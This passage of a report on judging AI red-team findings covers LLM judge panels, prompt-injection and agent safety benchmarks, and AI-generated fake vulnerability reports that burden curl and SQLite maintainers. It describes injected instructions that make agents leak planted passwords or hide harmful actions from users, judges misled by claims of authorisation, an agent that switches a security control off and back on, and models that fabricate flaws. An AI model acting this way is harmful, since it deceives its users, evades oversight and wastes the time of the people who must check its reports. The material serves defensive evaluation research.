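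Real panels look much like this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent.

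Using judges from different companies barely helped, since models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. Weighting votes by each judge's track record also helped little.

Those were language questions, and several of the models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. On a general benchmark, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, the three averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%, so voting was slightly worse than picking one of them at random.

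Adding weaker judges can help because they make different mistakes. A panel of eleven, made up of three strong models, three Gemini models and five small open models, scored 71.3% on the safety pairs. But it scored only 91.5% on the general benchmark, where the three strong models alone scored 93.3%, so a team would have to test its own mixture.

A majority vote among judges probably reduces some errors, but perhaps by less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) looked at verdicts that judges changed when someone reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict on less than 20% of the items where at least one did. If three judges each changed 5% of their verdicts independently, the majority verdict would change on at most 0.75% of items. But two such judges would both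 change their verdict on less than 3% of the items where at least one did, so an overlap near 20% would still mean a good deal of shared error.

Giving the judges different inputs may help too. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used the same AI model with different examples or context to classify the speakers at city council meetings. Their accuracies ranged from 84.7% to 86.7%, and a majority vote reached 87.7%. Requiring two of them to agree gave the best precision, and accepting a flag from either of two gave the best recall.

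### What red-team panels have found

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a panel that the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used in a large red-teaming campaign. One model scored answers during the tests, and five models from different companies then re-judged the 6,840 attempts it flagged. An attempt counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed.

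One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled 20.0% of the attempts harmful. The other four labeled between 58.3% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 66.5% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) harmful. Those four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with Gemini on only 53% to 59%.

Gemini voted "no harm" on 80% of the attempts, and on those the "four of five" threshold required all four other judges to vote "harm". Gemini may have been too lenient or the other four too strict. The votes alone are not enough to tell which, and nobody has checked a large sample of these verdicts by hand.

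Overall, 3,217 of the flags (47%) survived. The share ranged from 15.5% in one campaign to 93.8% in another. A different model did the first scoring in the 93.8% campaign, but even excluding that campaign, the share reached 71.8%. A team therefore can't assume that the survival rate from one campaign will hold in the next.

Franco also reports how the harm rate changes with the number of votes required. These are the figures for three Anthropic models that faced the same requests:

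| Tested model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks the most vulnerable if the rule requires only one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 does if it requires three or more.

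Franco argues that comparisons between the three models remain valid despite the panel's biases, because the same five judges assessed every model. This is doubtful, because in the FAR.AI audit a judge's false-positive rate depended on which model had written the answers. A panel could have the same problem if its members misread one model's style in the same way.

In a small manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning, which made them look like false alarms, but most of these went on to supply the harmful material. A reviewer who read only the first lines would have wrongly overturned the panel's verdict.

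Two judges can disagree just as badly. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents in simulated mail, payment and other services, with 250 scenarios for each agent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged every run. For the agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the harm rate was 50.0% if either judge's flag was enough and 19.6% if both had to agree. Across all four agents, both judges flagged 192 of the 1,000 scenarios, and only one judge flagged another 239.

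Each judge was more lenient than the other towards its own company's model. This could be favouritism, but Claude Opus 5 was also stricter than the other judge on the two agents from other companies, so general strictness may explain part of the difference. Jung and colleagues required both judges to agree for their main results, and they note that these comparisons measure sensitivity to the choice of judge, not accuracy.

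Judges probably agree more when the test spells out what counts as success. For each scenario, *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) specified a tool call and a phrase that had to appear in the record. As judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 92.1% of 178 attempts. The judges in *X-AgentRed* had to decide whether a harm was material and whether its cause was plausible, which leaves much more room for opinion.

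### When judges agree and are wrong

High agreement between models can be mistaken for accuracy. Erez and colleagues compared the default evaluators in the Garak scanner, which are mostly simple rules, with a judge that ran on Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The rise from 72% to 89% mentioned earlier came from switching to the Grok judge in those 22 categories, but it measures agreement with a third AI model, GPT-5.2.

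One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand to test GPT-5.2, which matched 93% of the labels. If that figure holds for the whole set, the Grok judge's agreement with a human could be as low as 82% or as high as 96%, depending on whether the two models made the same mistakes. By the same reasoning, the default evaluators' agreement with a human could be between 65% and 79%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

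A vote among three models did not improve on the best of them. GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 together scored 88.1%, while Grok alone scored 89.3%. In the Leak Replay category, the vote scored 64%, while Garak's default evaluator, a simple check that suits the task, scored 88%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces a score for how far a panel agrees. If p is the share of judges that flag an answer, then

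agreement = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the vote, which measures how evenly it is split. With four judges, a 2–2 split has an agreement score of 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. For a 3–1 split, p is 0.75 and H is 0.81, so one dissenter lowers the agreement score from 1 to 0.19. The score doesn't depend on which way the vote went, so a unanimous vote scores 1 whether it is for "harm" or "no harm".

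The research team compared this score with human labels for 100 kinds of harmful request. On several of them, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. The team also tested each judge's accuracy on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If errors were independent, a judge's accuracy on these answers would have been about the same as elsewhere. For three of the judges, it fell from just over half to between 17% and 30%. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

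These four judges are old and the sample was hard, but studies of other tasks have found the same pattern. In *STRIVE* (2026), all 11 judge configurations missed the same five of 30 items, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models repeated 82 of the 84 errors that a different kind of grading model had made with high confidence.

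### Tiebreakers and debate

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided the result when they split. The 45 tests covered ordinary failures, not harm. The judges split on none of the 15 reasoning tests, two of the 15 tool-use tests and five of the 15 instruction-following tests. One of those five prompts asked for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. The tested model wrote several paragraphs. Two judges called this a failure, one passed it, and GPT-4o-mini ruled it a failure.

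That ruling had a basis because Khandelwal had written down in advance that the three-sentence limit took priority. Without such a rule, the tiebreaker would only have added a fourth opinion. The tiebreaker, GPT-4o-mini, also wasn't fully independent, because it wrote some of the attacks when earlier attempts had failed.

Debate is a more serious attempt to improve the verdict because it makes the models examine the answer more closely before they decide. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on HAJailBench, the paper's own set of 11,100 human-labelled answers. The system first screens out obvious refusals and picks five safety questions that suit the case. A critic then argues that the answer is unsafe, and a defender offers more innocent readings. After up to three rounds, a judge reads the exchange and scores the answer.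 All three roles ran on the same small model, Qwen3-14B.

Without debate, the system's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57. One round of debate raised it to 0.70 and three rounds raised it to 0.73, but it fell slightly with a fourth and fifth. The extra computation can't explain the whole gain, because JailJudge, an older multi-agent system, cost about the same on the same model and reached only 0.55. A single GPT-4o judge did slightly better than the debate, at 0.76, but cost roughly twice as much.

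The comparison with GPT-4o has a weakness, because the way people rechecked labels may have raised GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels. They rechecked a label when the human score, GPT-4o's score and another model's score were more than two points apart. They didn't see the models' scores, but mistakes that humans and GPT-4o had both made were less likely to be rechecked.

Debate seems worth using when a team can only run a small judge and the hard part is reading the answer carefully. It can't help when the fact that would settle the finding isn't in the record. In the group e-mail case, the critic could argue that the group might include an outsider and the defender that it is probably all staff, but neither could look at the membership list. Lin and colleagues recommend automated judges for triage and for comparing systems, but not as a replacement for human oversight when the stakes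 are high.

### Using disagreement to sort findings

Disagreement among judges is most useful for deciding which findings to review first. In Kohli's test, the majority was wrong on 9% of unanimous items and 37% of split ones. People who read every split item would have seen about 251 of the majority's 280 errors and missed the other 29, which were in unanimous items. But they would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items, so on hard material this saves less work than it seems to.

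A team that sorts this way should therefore read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including the unanimous "no harm" ones. A panel that re-judges only flagged answers can't catch harms the first judge missed. Measuring the correlation between judges is not a safe substitute for reading verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues reversed some reference labels to simulate judges failing together, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even as the majority became less reliable. They recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted labels, and their own method needed about 100.

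How the judges split can also show what is missing. If they keep splitting on one category of test, the rule for that category may be unclear, and the owner can fix the rule once instead of ruling on every case. If they split on a single finding, their stated reasons may show that they assumed different facts, such as who belongs to a mailing list. The team can make both checks if it stores each judge's verdict and reasons, not just the total. It can also recalculate its results under another voting rule without rerunning the judges, and report the range when the rule makes a large difference.

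A majority vote is a poor reason to close a finding. If four out of five judges rate the group e-mail harmless, their verdicts probably assume that the group contains only employees, while the fifth may assume that it includes outsiders. Checking the membership list would provide better evidence than all five verdicts.

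## What can be checked before a person is asked?

A doubtful finding usually needs new evidence, and software can collect much of it before a person has to review the finding. The usual checks, from cheapest to most expensive, are applying fixed rules to the agent's recorded actions, looking for markers planted before the test, repeating the test, inspecting the environment afterwards, and asking a specialist.

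A team should skip any check whose result could not change the verdict. Repeating the group e-mail test, for example, might show that the agent would send the document again, but it would not show who belongs to the group.

The evidence that is easiest to collect also tends to be the easiest to fake. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* ranks evidence by how well it resists manipulation. The final state of the environment comes first, then the agent's tool calls, which are its commands to other software, and then its words. The paper's testing framework relies on the agent's words only when the text itself is the harm, such as a reply that contains a password.

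### Fixed checks on actions

A fixed check compares the agent's tool calls, or their results, with a pattern that someone wrote in advance. It takes almost no compute to run and always returns the same output for the same record.

*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a security layer that uses fixed rules to give each proposed tool call a risk score from 0 to 1, with 0.95 for deleting a database. The software approves calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a judge model, which labels them safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the label is uncertain, the model then analyses whether the call came from the user's request or from an attacker's instructions. The system screens live actions, but a team could apply the same steps in the same order to finished tests. The final analysis takes more computation but adds no outside facts, because the model is still working from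 the agent's record.

Fixed checks fail when harm takes a route that their author did not foresee. Setia and colleagues tested checks that looked for a specific result, such as a stolen file in a certain folder. On the original file-system tasks, these checks were right in seven of eight cases. When the researchers changed only the destination folder, the checks were wrong in all eight. A rule against mailing confidential documents to outside addresses would similarly miss the e-mail example, because the group's address is internal.

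Some findings combine a question that a program can answer with one that it can't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer to the user.

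A program judged the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target call, or by looking for the target command, file change or click. A language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three written criteria, with a cut-off of 7 that the organisers had not tuned on this data. The model did not receive the attacker's hidden text. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

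This arrangement uses the model's judgment only where it is needed, but the combined verdict can hide harm. Among attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in which the program confirmed the harmful action, only about 24% also passed the final-answer test. The rest counted as failures even though the agent took the harmful action, often perhaps because the final answer revealed it. An owner would want to know about those too, so a triage team should store the program's and the model's verdicts separately.

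### Planted markers

A planted marker is a unique piece of false data, such as a made-up password, that testers put where a leak would expose it. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that gives the tested model made-up secrets so that the judge can tell a real leak from a plausible invention. If the participants declared a marker in advance, its appearance settles the result without another call to a model.

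Markers can also reveal leaks that the trajectory doesn't show. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a malicious software package that secretly sends out passwords. The trajectory may contain only the installation command and a success message, but the receiving server's log would contain the passwords.

One benchmark has 212 risky programming tasks, several of which use markers such as planted passwords. In one task, the agent has to look up an error count with a tool. The tool's description includes an instruction to attach the agent's settings, which contain the planted passwords. A local service records everything the agent sends. If a planted password is in that record, the agent leaked it, even if it also found the right error count.

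The absence of a marker is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have altered the data before sending it. The detector in another task therefore looks for the planted values in several encodings. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) hides an identifier in several layers of a document's text, so that a cooperating AI service can detect it if any layer survives. An agent that paraphrased the contents would probably evade both methods.

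A team can't add a marker to a test that has already run. For the group e-mail, it would have to rerun the test with a marked document and look for copies outside the company, and it could look only in mailboxes it controls.

### Repeating the test

Feng and colleagues ran every task four times with each combination of model and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. For Claude Opus 4.8, 769 pairs of task and harness qualified for the safety score. The agent caused harm at least once in 195 of them. It did so in all four runs for 103 pairs, in two or three runs for 55, and in only one run for 37.

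Based on these counts, a team that saw one of the harmful runs and repeated the test three times would get three clean runs about 6% of the time, and might wrongly dismiss the finding as a false alarm.

The competition's winning attacks were less repeatable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran some of them on the models they had originally succeeded against, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This is likely in part because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, so some winning attacks had worked by luck.

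A clean rerun also means little if the agent never got far enough to do harm. To check for this, Feng and colleagues paired each risky task with a harmless one that required similar steps. If an agent failed the harmless task in any of its four runs, they left the risky task out of that agent's safety score.

Inspecting the environment can take less time than repeating a run. The median run in this benchmark took 185 seconds, while one of the inspecting judges described below took 148 seconds per case on other tasks. The team must inspect the environment, or save a copy of it, before resetting it for the next test.

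### A judge that inspects the environment

Setia and colleagues tested whether a judge that inspects the environment finds harms that a judge that reads only the trajectory misses. They compared three judges that used the same model and the same definition of harm. One received only the trajectory, including the agent's final message. Another received only the environment's state, which it inspected with read-only tools. The third had both.

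Two of the three test environments came from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of red-teaming tasks. The agent ran commands on a file system in one and used a web browser in the other. The third environment was OS-Harm. Its 150 labelled tests had already finished, so the state judge worked from recorded screens and files.

The table shows how many confirmed harms each arrangement caught. In the third row, a case counted as flagged if either of the two separate judges flagged it. The last column shows false alarms on OS-Harm's harmless tests.

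| Judge | File system (44 harms) | Browser (22 harms) | OS-Harm (61 harms) | False alarms (86 harmless tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 30 (68%) | 5 (23%) | 41 (67%) | 6 |
| State only | 39 (89%) | 21 (95%) | 39 (64%) | 14 |
| Either of these two | 41 (93%) | 21 (95%) | 47 (77%) | 15 |
| One judge with both sources | 40 (91%) | 20 (91%) | 42 (69%) | 14 |

Across the file system and browser, the trajectory judge caught 53% of the harms, and the two separate judges together caught 94%. Nearly all of that gain came from the state judge, which caught 91% alone. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge caught 67%, and the separate judges together caught 77%. The state judge added six real harms and nine false alarms there.

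Across all three environments, the trajectory judge caught ten harms that the state judge missed. Eight of these were OS-Harm tests in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. The state judge may have done somewhat better on OS-Harm than the table suggests. People labelled those tests from the trajectories, so some of the state judge's 14 false alarms could be real harms that the trajectories didn't show.

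The samples are small. In the browser environment, one harm changes recall by almost five percentage points. The researchers used only one agent model in each environment and did not rerun the judges to see whether their verdicts were stable.

If a judge never observed the relevant evidence, the study recorded an abstention ("undefined") and left the case out of its comparison of the two separate judges. The state judge's 26 abstentions in the browser were all on harmless tests, so they did not affect its recall. But a team that sent every flag and abstention to a person would have had to review 26 harmless cases along with the 21 real harms.

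On OS-Harm, the state judge cost about 3.6 cents per case with a DeepSeek model and 51 cents with GPT-4.1. A single judge given both sources cost 2.1 cents and 27 cents, respectively. Using two separate judges adds the cost of a trajectory judge call to that of the state judge.

The group e-mail suits this kind of inspection. In Setia and colleagues' version, the state judge looks up the group's members and finds the external address. Its flag is enough, even though the trajectory judge found no harm. A simple program could also find the address by comparing the membership list with the staff directory. It should use the list from when the agent sent the message, because people may have joined or left since.

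Inspection can also correct an agent's honest mistakes. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the agent ran a suspicious program on copied files in a temporary folder and concluded that it did nothing. The program had written ten junk files to the real workspace, where the agent hadn't looked.

A check of the final state can still miss harm that the agent has undone. For example, an agent could switch off a security control, finish its task and switch the control back on. For some tasks of this kind, Feng and colleagues monitored changes during the run and counted the violation even if the agent restored the setting. They left runs with missing evidence unresolved unless other evidence established harm.

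### Why one judge with both sources did worse

The judge with both sources checked much less than the state judge, although it could in principle catch everything that the separate judges catch. Over the same 150 OS-Harm tests, with the same model and budget, the judge with both sources made an average of 12.6 tool calls per test, and the state judge made 24.1. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5.

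In one browser test, the state judge detected the harm, but it returned "no harm" when it was also given the trajectory. The trajectory already contained a complete account of events, and the model probably relied on that account instead of checking it.

The drop in checking is well supported, but its effect on recall is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, the judge with both sources missed more harms than the state judge, but the paper's tables show this only in the browser. Two separate judges together caught one more harm than the judge with both sources in each of the DecodingTrust environments, and five more on OS-Harm. On half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the separate judges caught 25 of 30 harms between them, and the judge with both sources caught 23. A team could also have one judge finish its inspection before it sees the trajectory, but the study did not test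 this.

Separate judges offer some protection against misleading wording. The attacker and the agent both write parts of the trajectory, so what they write can mislead a judge that reads it. Setia and colleagues had an agent run the same harmful commands under differently worded instructions. The trajectory judge caught four of six cases when the agent had to confirm that it had completed the task, but only one of six when the instructions also claimed full authorisation. The judges with access to the state, including the one that also had the trajectory, caught all six under both sets of instructions. Six cases are too few to establish the size of the effect.

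When the separate judges disagree, the team has a good reason to ask a person. On OS-Harm, this rule would have sent 24 of 147 tests for review, and 14 of those were real harms. It would have missed another 14 real harms that both judges had marked as harmless.

Setia and colleagues do not recommend running the state judge continuously, because it is expensive and its behaviour varies between runs. They suggest using it once across a set of tests and then writing fixed checks for the new routes to harm it finds.

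### Asking a specialist

If the missing evidence is expert knowledge, inspecting the environment won't help. In one documented case of specialist review, on nuclear weapons, the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

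Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a year of testing produced a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations with Claude. Such conversations are hard to classify automatically because a legitimate researcher and someone trying to build a bomb may ask similar questions.

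The NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' data with the NNSA. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and sent the NNSA its classifier's results on them. The agency checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts and that the classifier was 96% accurate, but could still flag harmless conversations.

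The specialists checked the judge on examples instead of ruling on each real finding. This makes good use of scarce experts, because one round of review can improve the verdicts on a very large number of conversations. But the 96% figure applies to artificial prompts, and a flag on a real conversation may still need a qualified person to assess it.

Specialists can also search for faults themselves. OpenAI gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, early access to its ChatGPT Agent. A CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents then red-teamed the released system. Such a team can often prove a software flaw by exploiting it. CAISI also helped analyze the prompt injection competition, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

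OpenAI's network of testers also attacked ChatGPT Agent, in some cases trying to extract biological information. VentureBeat, drawing on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), reports that they submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

### What remains uncheckable

**Rare events** may need more test runs than a team can afford. If a fault appears with probability q in each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is

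(1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that appears once in 20 runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 repeats. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 clean runs. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs needs 2,995, which would take more than six days if run one after another at 185 seconds each. Yet an agent that handled 100,000 similar tasks a day would show the fault about 100 times daily.

Long-term effects may appear only after the test has ended, but a team can sometimes look for the cause instead. Feng and colleagues include tasks in which the harm is a new login key or scheduled program that would allow unauthorised access later, and a detector can find either one immediately. Effects on people, such as the harm from following slightly bad medical advice for months, are much harder to detect early.

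**Dangerous chemical or biological content** is hard to verify because the test itself could be hazardous. Feng and colleagues could safely let agents leak passwords and delete files because the passwords were fake and the files disposable. A complete recipe for a nerve agent cannot be tested as safely, since proving that it works would mean making the substance. A specialist can judge whether the steps are plausible by comparing them with known methods, but this does not confirm that the recipe works.

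Secrecy rules may also limit who can read the answer, and it could leak from each additional reviewer or outside AI service that receives it. Some of these findings will therefore never be fully verified. The team should record such a finding as "plausible according to a specialist, not tested", so that the owner doesn't mistake the opinion for a confirmed result.

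## What have false reports cost the people who must check them?

The largest test so far of people checking machine-generated findings comes from software security. AI tools now search code for flaws, and the people who maintain the code have to work out which reported flaws are real.

These findings are easier to verify than most harmful model behaviour, because someone who says that an attacker can crash a program can often supply a reproducer, a short script that triggers the crash, for the maintainers to run. A reproducer proves that there is a bug, but not that the bug is a vulnerability, meaning one that an attacker could use to do harm. Still, if checking these findings takes a lot of work, checking findings that nobody can test by running a script probably does too.

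### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, installed roughly 30 billion times in phones, cars and other devices. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the bounty had uncovered 81 vulnerabilities for a little over $90,000.

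By then the reports were getting worse. About 20% of those in 2025 were obvious "AI slop", Stenberg's term for reports that a language model had made up, sometimes with fake crash logs. Only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had helped with many of the other false reports but couldn't be sure.

Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Only one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team did at least 30 hours of checking for each genuine vulnerability. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could take all of that time.

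Reporters risked little for a chance at an award that averaged about $1,100. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered a reporter's reputation score for a bad report, but anyone could escape this by opening a new account. Some people suggested charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports. Stenberg thought this hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the fee.

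The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. The number of reports fell sharply, but Stenberg could not tell whether the end of the bounty had caused the drop or reporters hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub's reporting tools didn't suit the team, so it went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

### Accurate reports that took longer to check

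Reports from March onwards were much better. Almost all involved AI, but the invented ones had nearly disappeared. In April, Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement, because people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Better AI models are a likelier cause.

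The workload grew even though the precision of the reports had tripled. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), more than one report was arriving per day by late May, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports took up almost all of Stenberg's working days. If the team was still confirming about 15% of them, it was getting about six reports a week that were not vulnerabilities, up from about two a week in the first half of 2025.

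Each report also took longer to check. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each issue takes hours to days, better reports take longer, and the fix itself is usually quick. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code for its name. But if the report describes a real fault that appears only under a strange combination of settings, someone has to work out whether any application would use that combination.

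In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model then open only to selected organisations, ran it on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but only the AI had confirmed them, by rereading the source code. Curl's team spent several hours checking them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

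The next month, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and produced a list of 22 issues. As of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for June 12, 2026, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

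| Reports to curl | Date | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | First half of 2025 | about 5% |
| All submissions | Spring 2026 | 15–16% |
| Mythos scan | May 2026 | 1 of 5 |
| Trail of Bits audit | June 2026 | 1 of 22 issues |
| OSS Scanner | November 2026 | 5 of 45 |

Only 11% of the OSS Scanner's findings were vulnerabilities, though 91% were real bugs. The first figure is low partly because curl had recently stopped counting the most far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities. About 43% of ordinary submissions earlier in 2026 were "just a bug". Fixing these bugs improves curl, but because they are reported as vulnerabilities, the team has to treat each one as urgent until it has investigated the security claim.

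The reports also identified many real vulnerabilities. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 in 2026, as many as its bounty had produced between 2019 and mid-2025. Nearly all were of low or medium severity.

### Closing the door for a month

In July 2026, curl refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg said afterwards that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation, which they had put off to handle security reports. No emergency arose, though he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

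A serious report could have arrived that month. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours, gave it curl's first "high" severity rating since 2023 and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived on 1 July, the team would not have read it until 3 August.

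The team still accepts reports but has since found a way to spread the work of checking them. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file anything below high severity in public, where outsiders can help to assess it. Stenberg says the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions as below high severity. Each report takes as much work as before, though, and attackers get somewhat longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix.

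### Invented flaws in a public catalogue

False reports do more harm when they get past the people who know the code. Security teams around the world use the CVE catalogue, a public list that numbers each known software flaw, to help decide what to patch. The curl project can keep bad reports out of the catalogue because it assigns the numbers for its own flaws, but SQLite, a widely used database program, doesn't assign its own.

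In late July 2026, dozens of new entries, most of them about SQLite, appeared in the catalogue with links to a newly created GitHub account. Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026) that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated, apparently by a language model. The other described a real bug.

Berger's article goes through six of the SQLite entries. The researchers compared each with the source code, then ran its attack code on a clean copy of SQLite with a tool that detects memory errors. Three of the attacks ran as ordinary database commands and did no damage, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed. One entry cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another said that a later version had fixed the flaw, but the relevant file was identical in both versions.

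The entries got through because nobody in the chain had to test them. Almost anyone can submit a flaw and suggest a severity score through a public form run by MITRE, the non-profit that administers much of the catalogue. Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to check new entries by hand, but they cut back in February 2024 because of a surge of reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now adds some information, but it doesn't have to reproduce the flaw.

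The NVD therefore rated invented flaws as critical, and CISA's data listed them as critical too. The software company Red Hat gave one of them 10 out of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Apparently none of the three had run the code. They were all relying on the same text, like a panel of judges reading one transcript, so their ratings only looked like agreement among independent experts.

In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp (2026), complained that MITRE accepts CVE entries without validation but demands plenty of validation before removing one. He also said MITRE had never contacted the developers. The software company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that, on the day JFrog published its analysis, MITRE appeared to have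 rejected the whole batch.

The entries were public for only a few days, and nobody has published an estimate of the hours companies spent on them. Constantin (2026) suggests in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that fake entries are most likely to fool AI agents trusted to fix bugs. Berger warns that such an agent might try to patch a function that doesn't exist and make unnecessary changes as it does so. A simple program could have caught several of these entries before publication by checking whether the cited functions and line numbers existed.

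A project that controls its own catalogue entries can still have to spend time defending its decision to dismiss a finding. One reporter appealed to MITRE after curl declined to list a bug that appeared only with an invalid form of web address and under several other unlikely conditions. Stenberg recounts that MITRE asked for curl's reasons in February, May and June, and got much the same answer each time. MITRE ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, more than six months after curl had fixed the bug.

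### Filtering findings before anyone receives them

It would be cheaper to stop false findings before they reach a maintainer. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system for doing this, called MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised AI agents look for flaws and try to prove them. After mapping the code and the places where an attacker could get in, it works in four steps:

1. **Scan.** Agents called auditors read the code and propose findings, with evidence for each.
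2. **Debate.** Other agents argue for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The system merges findings that describe the same flaw, for example because one patch would fix them all.
4. **Prove.** Where the type of flaw allows it, the system builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it.

The last step adds new evidence, but it can take a lot of preparation. To test the Windows component that manages log files, Microsoft wrote an add-on that can build a log file to trigger a suspected flaw. Microsoft says that a candidate finding without a proof is in practice "an entry on a triage ...".

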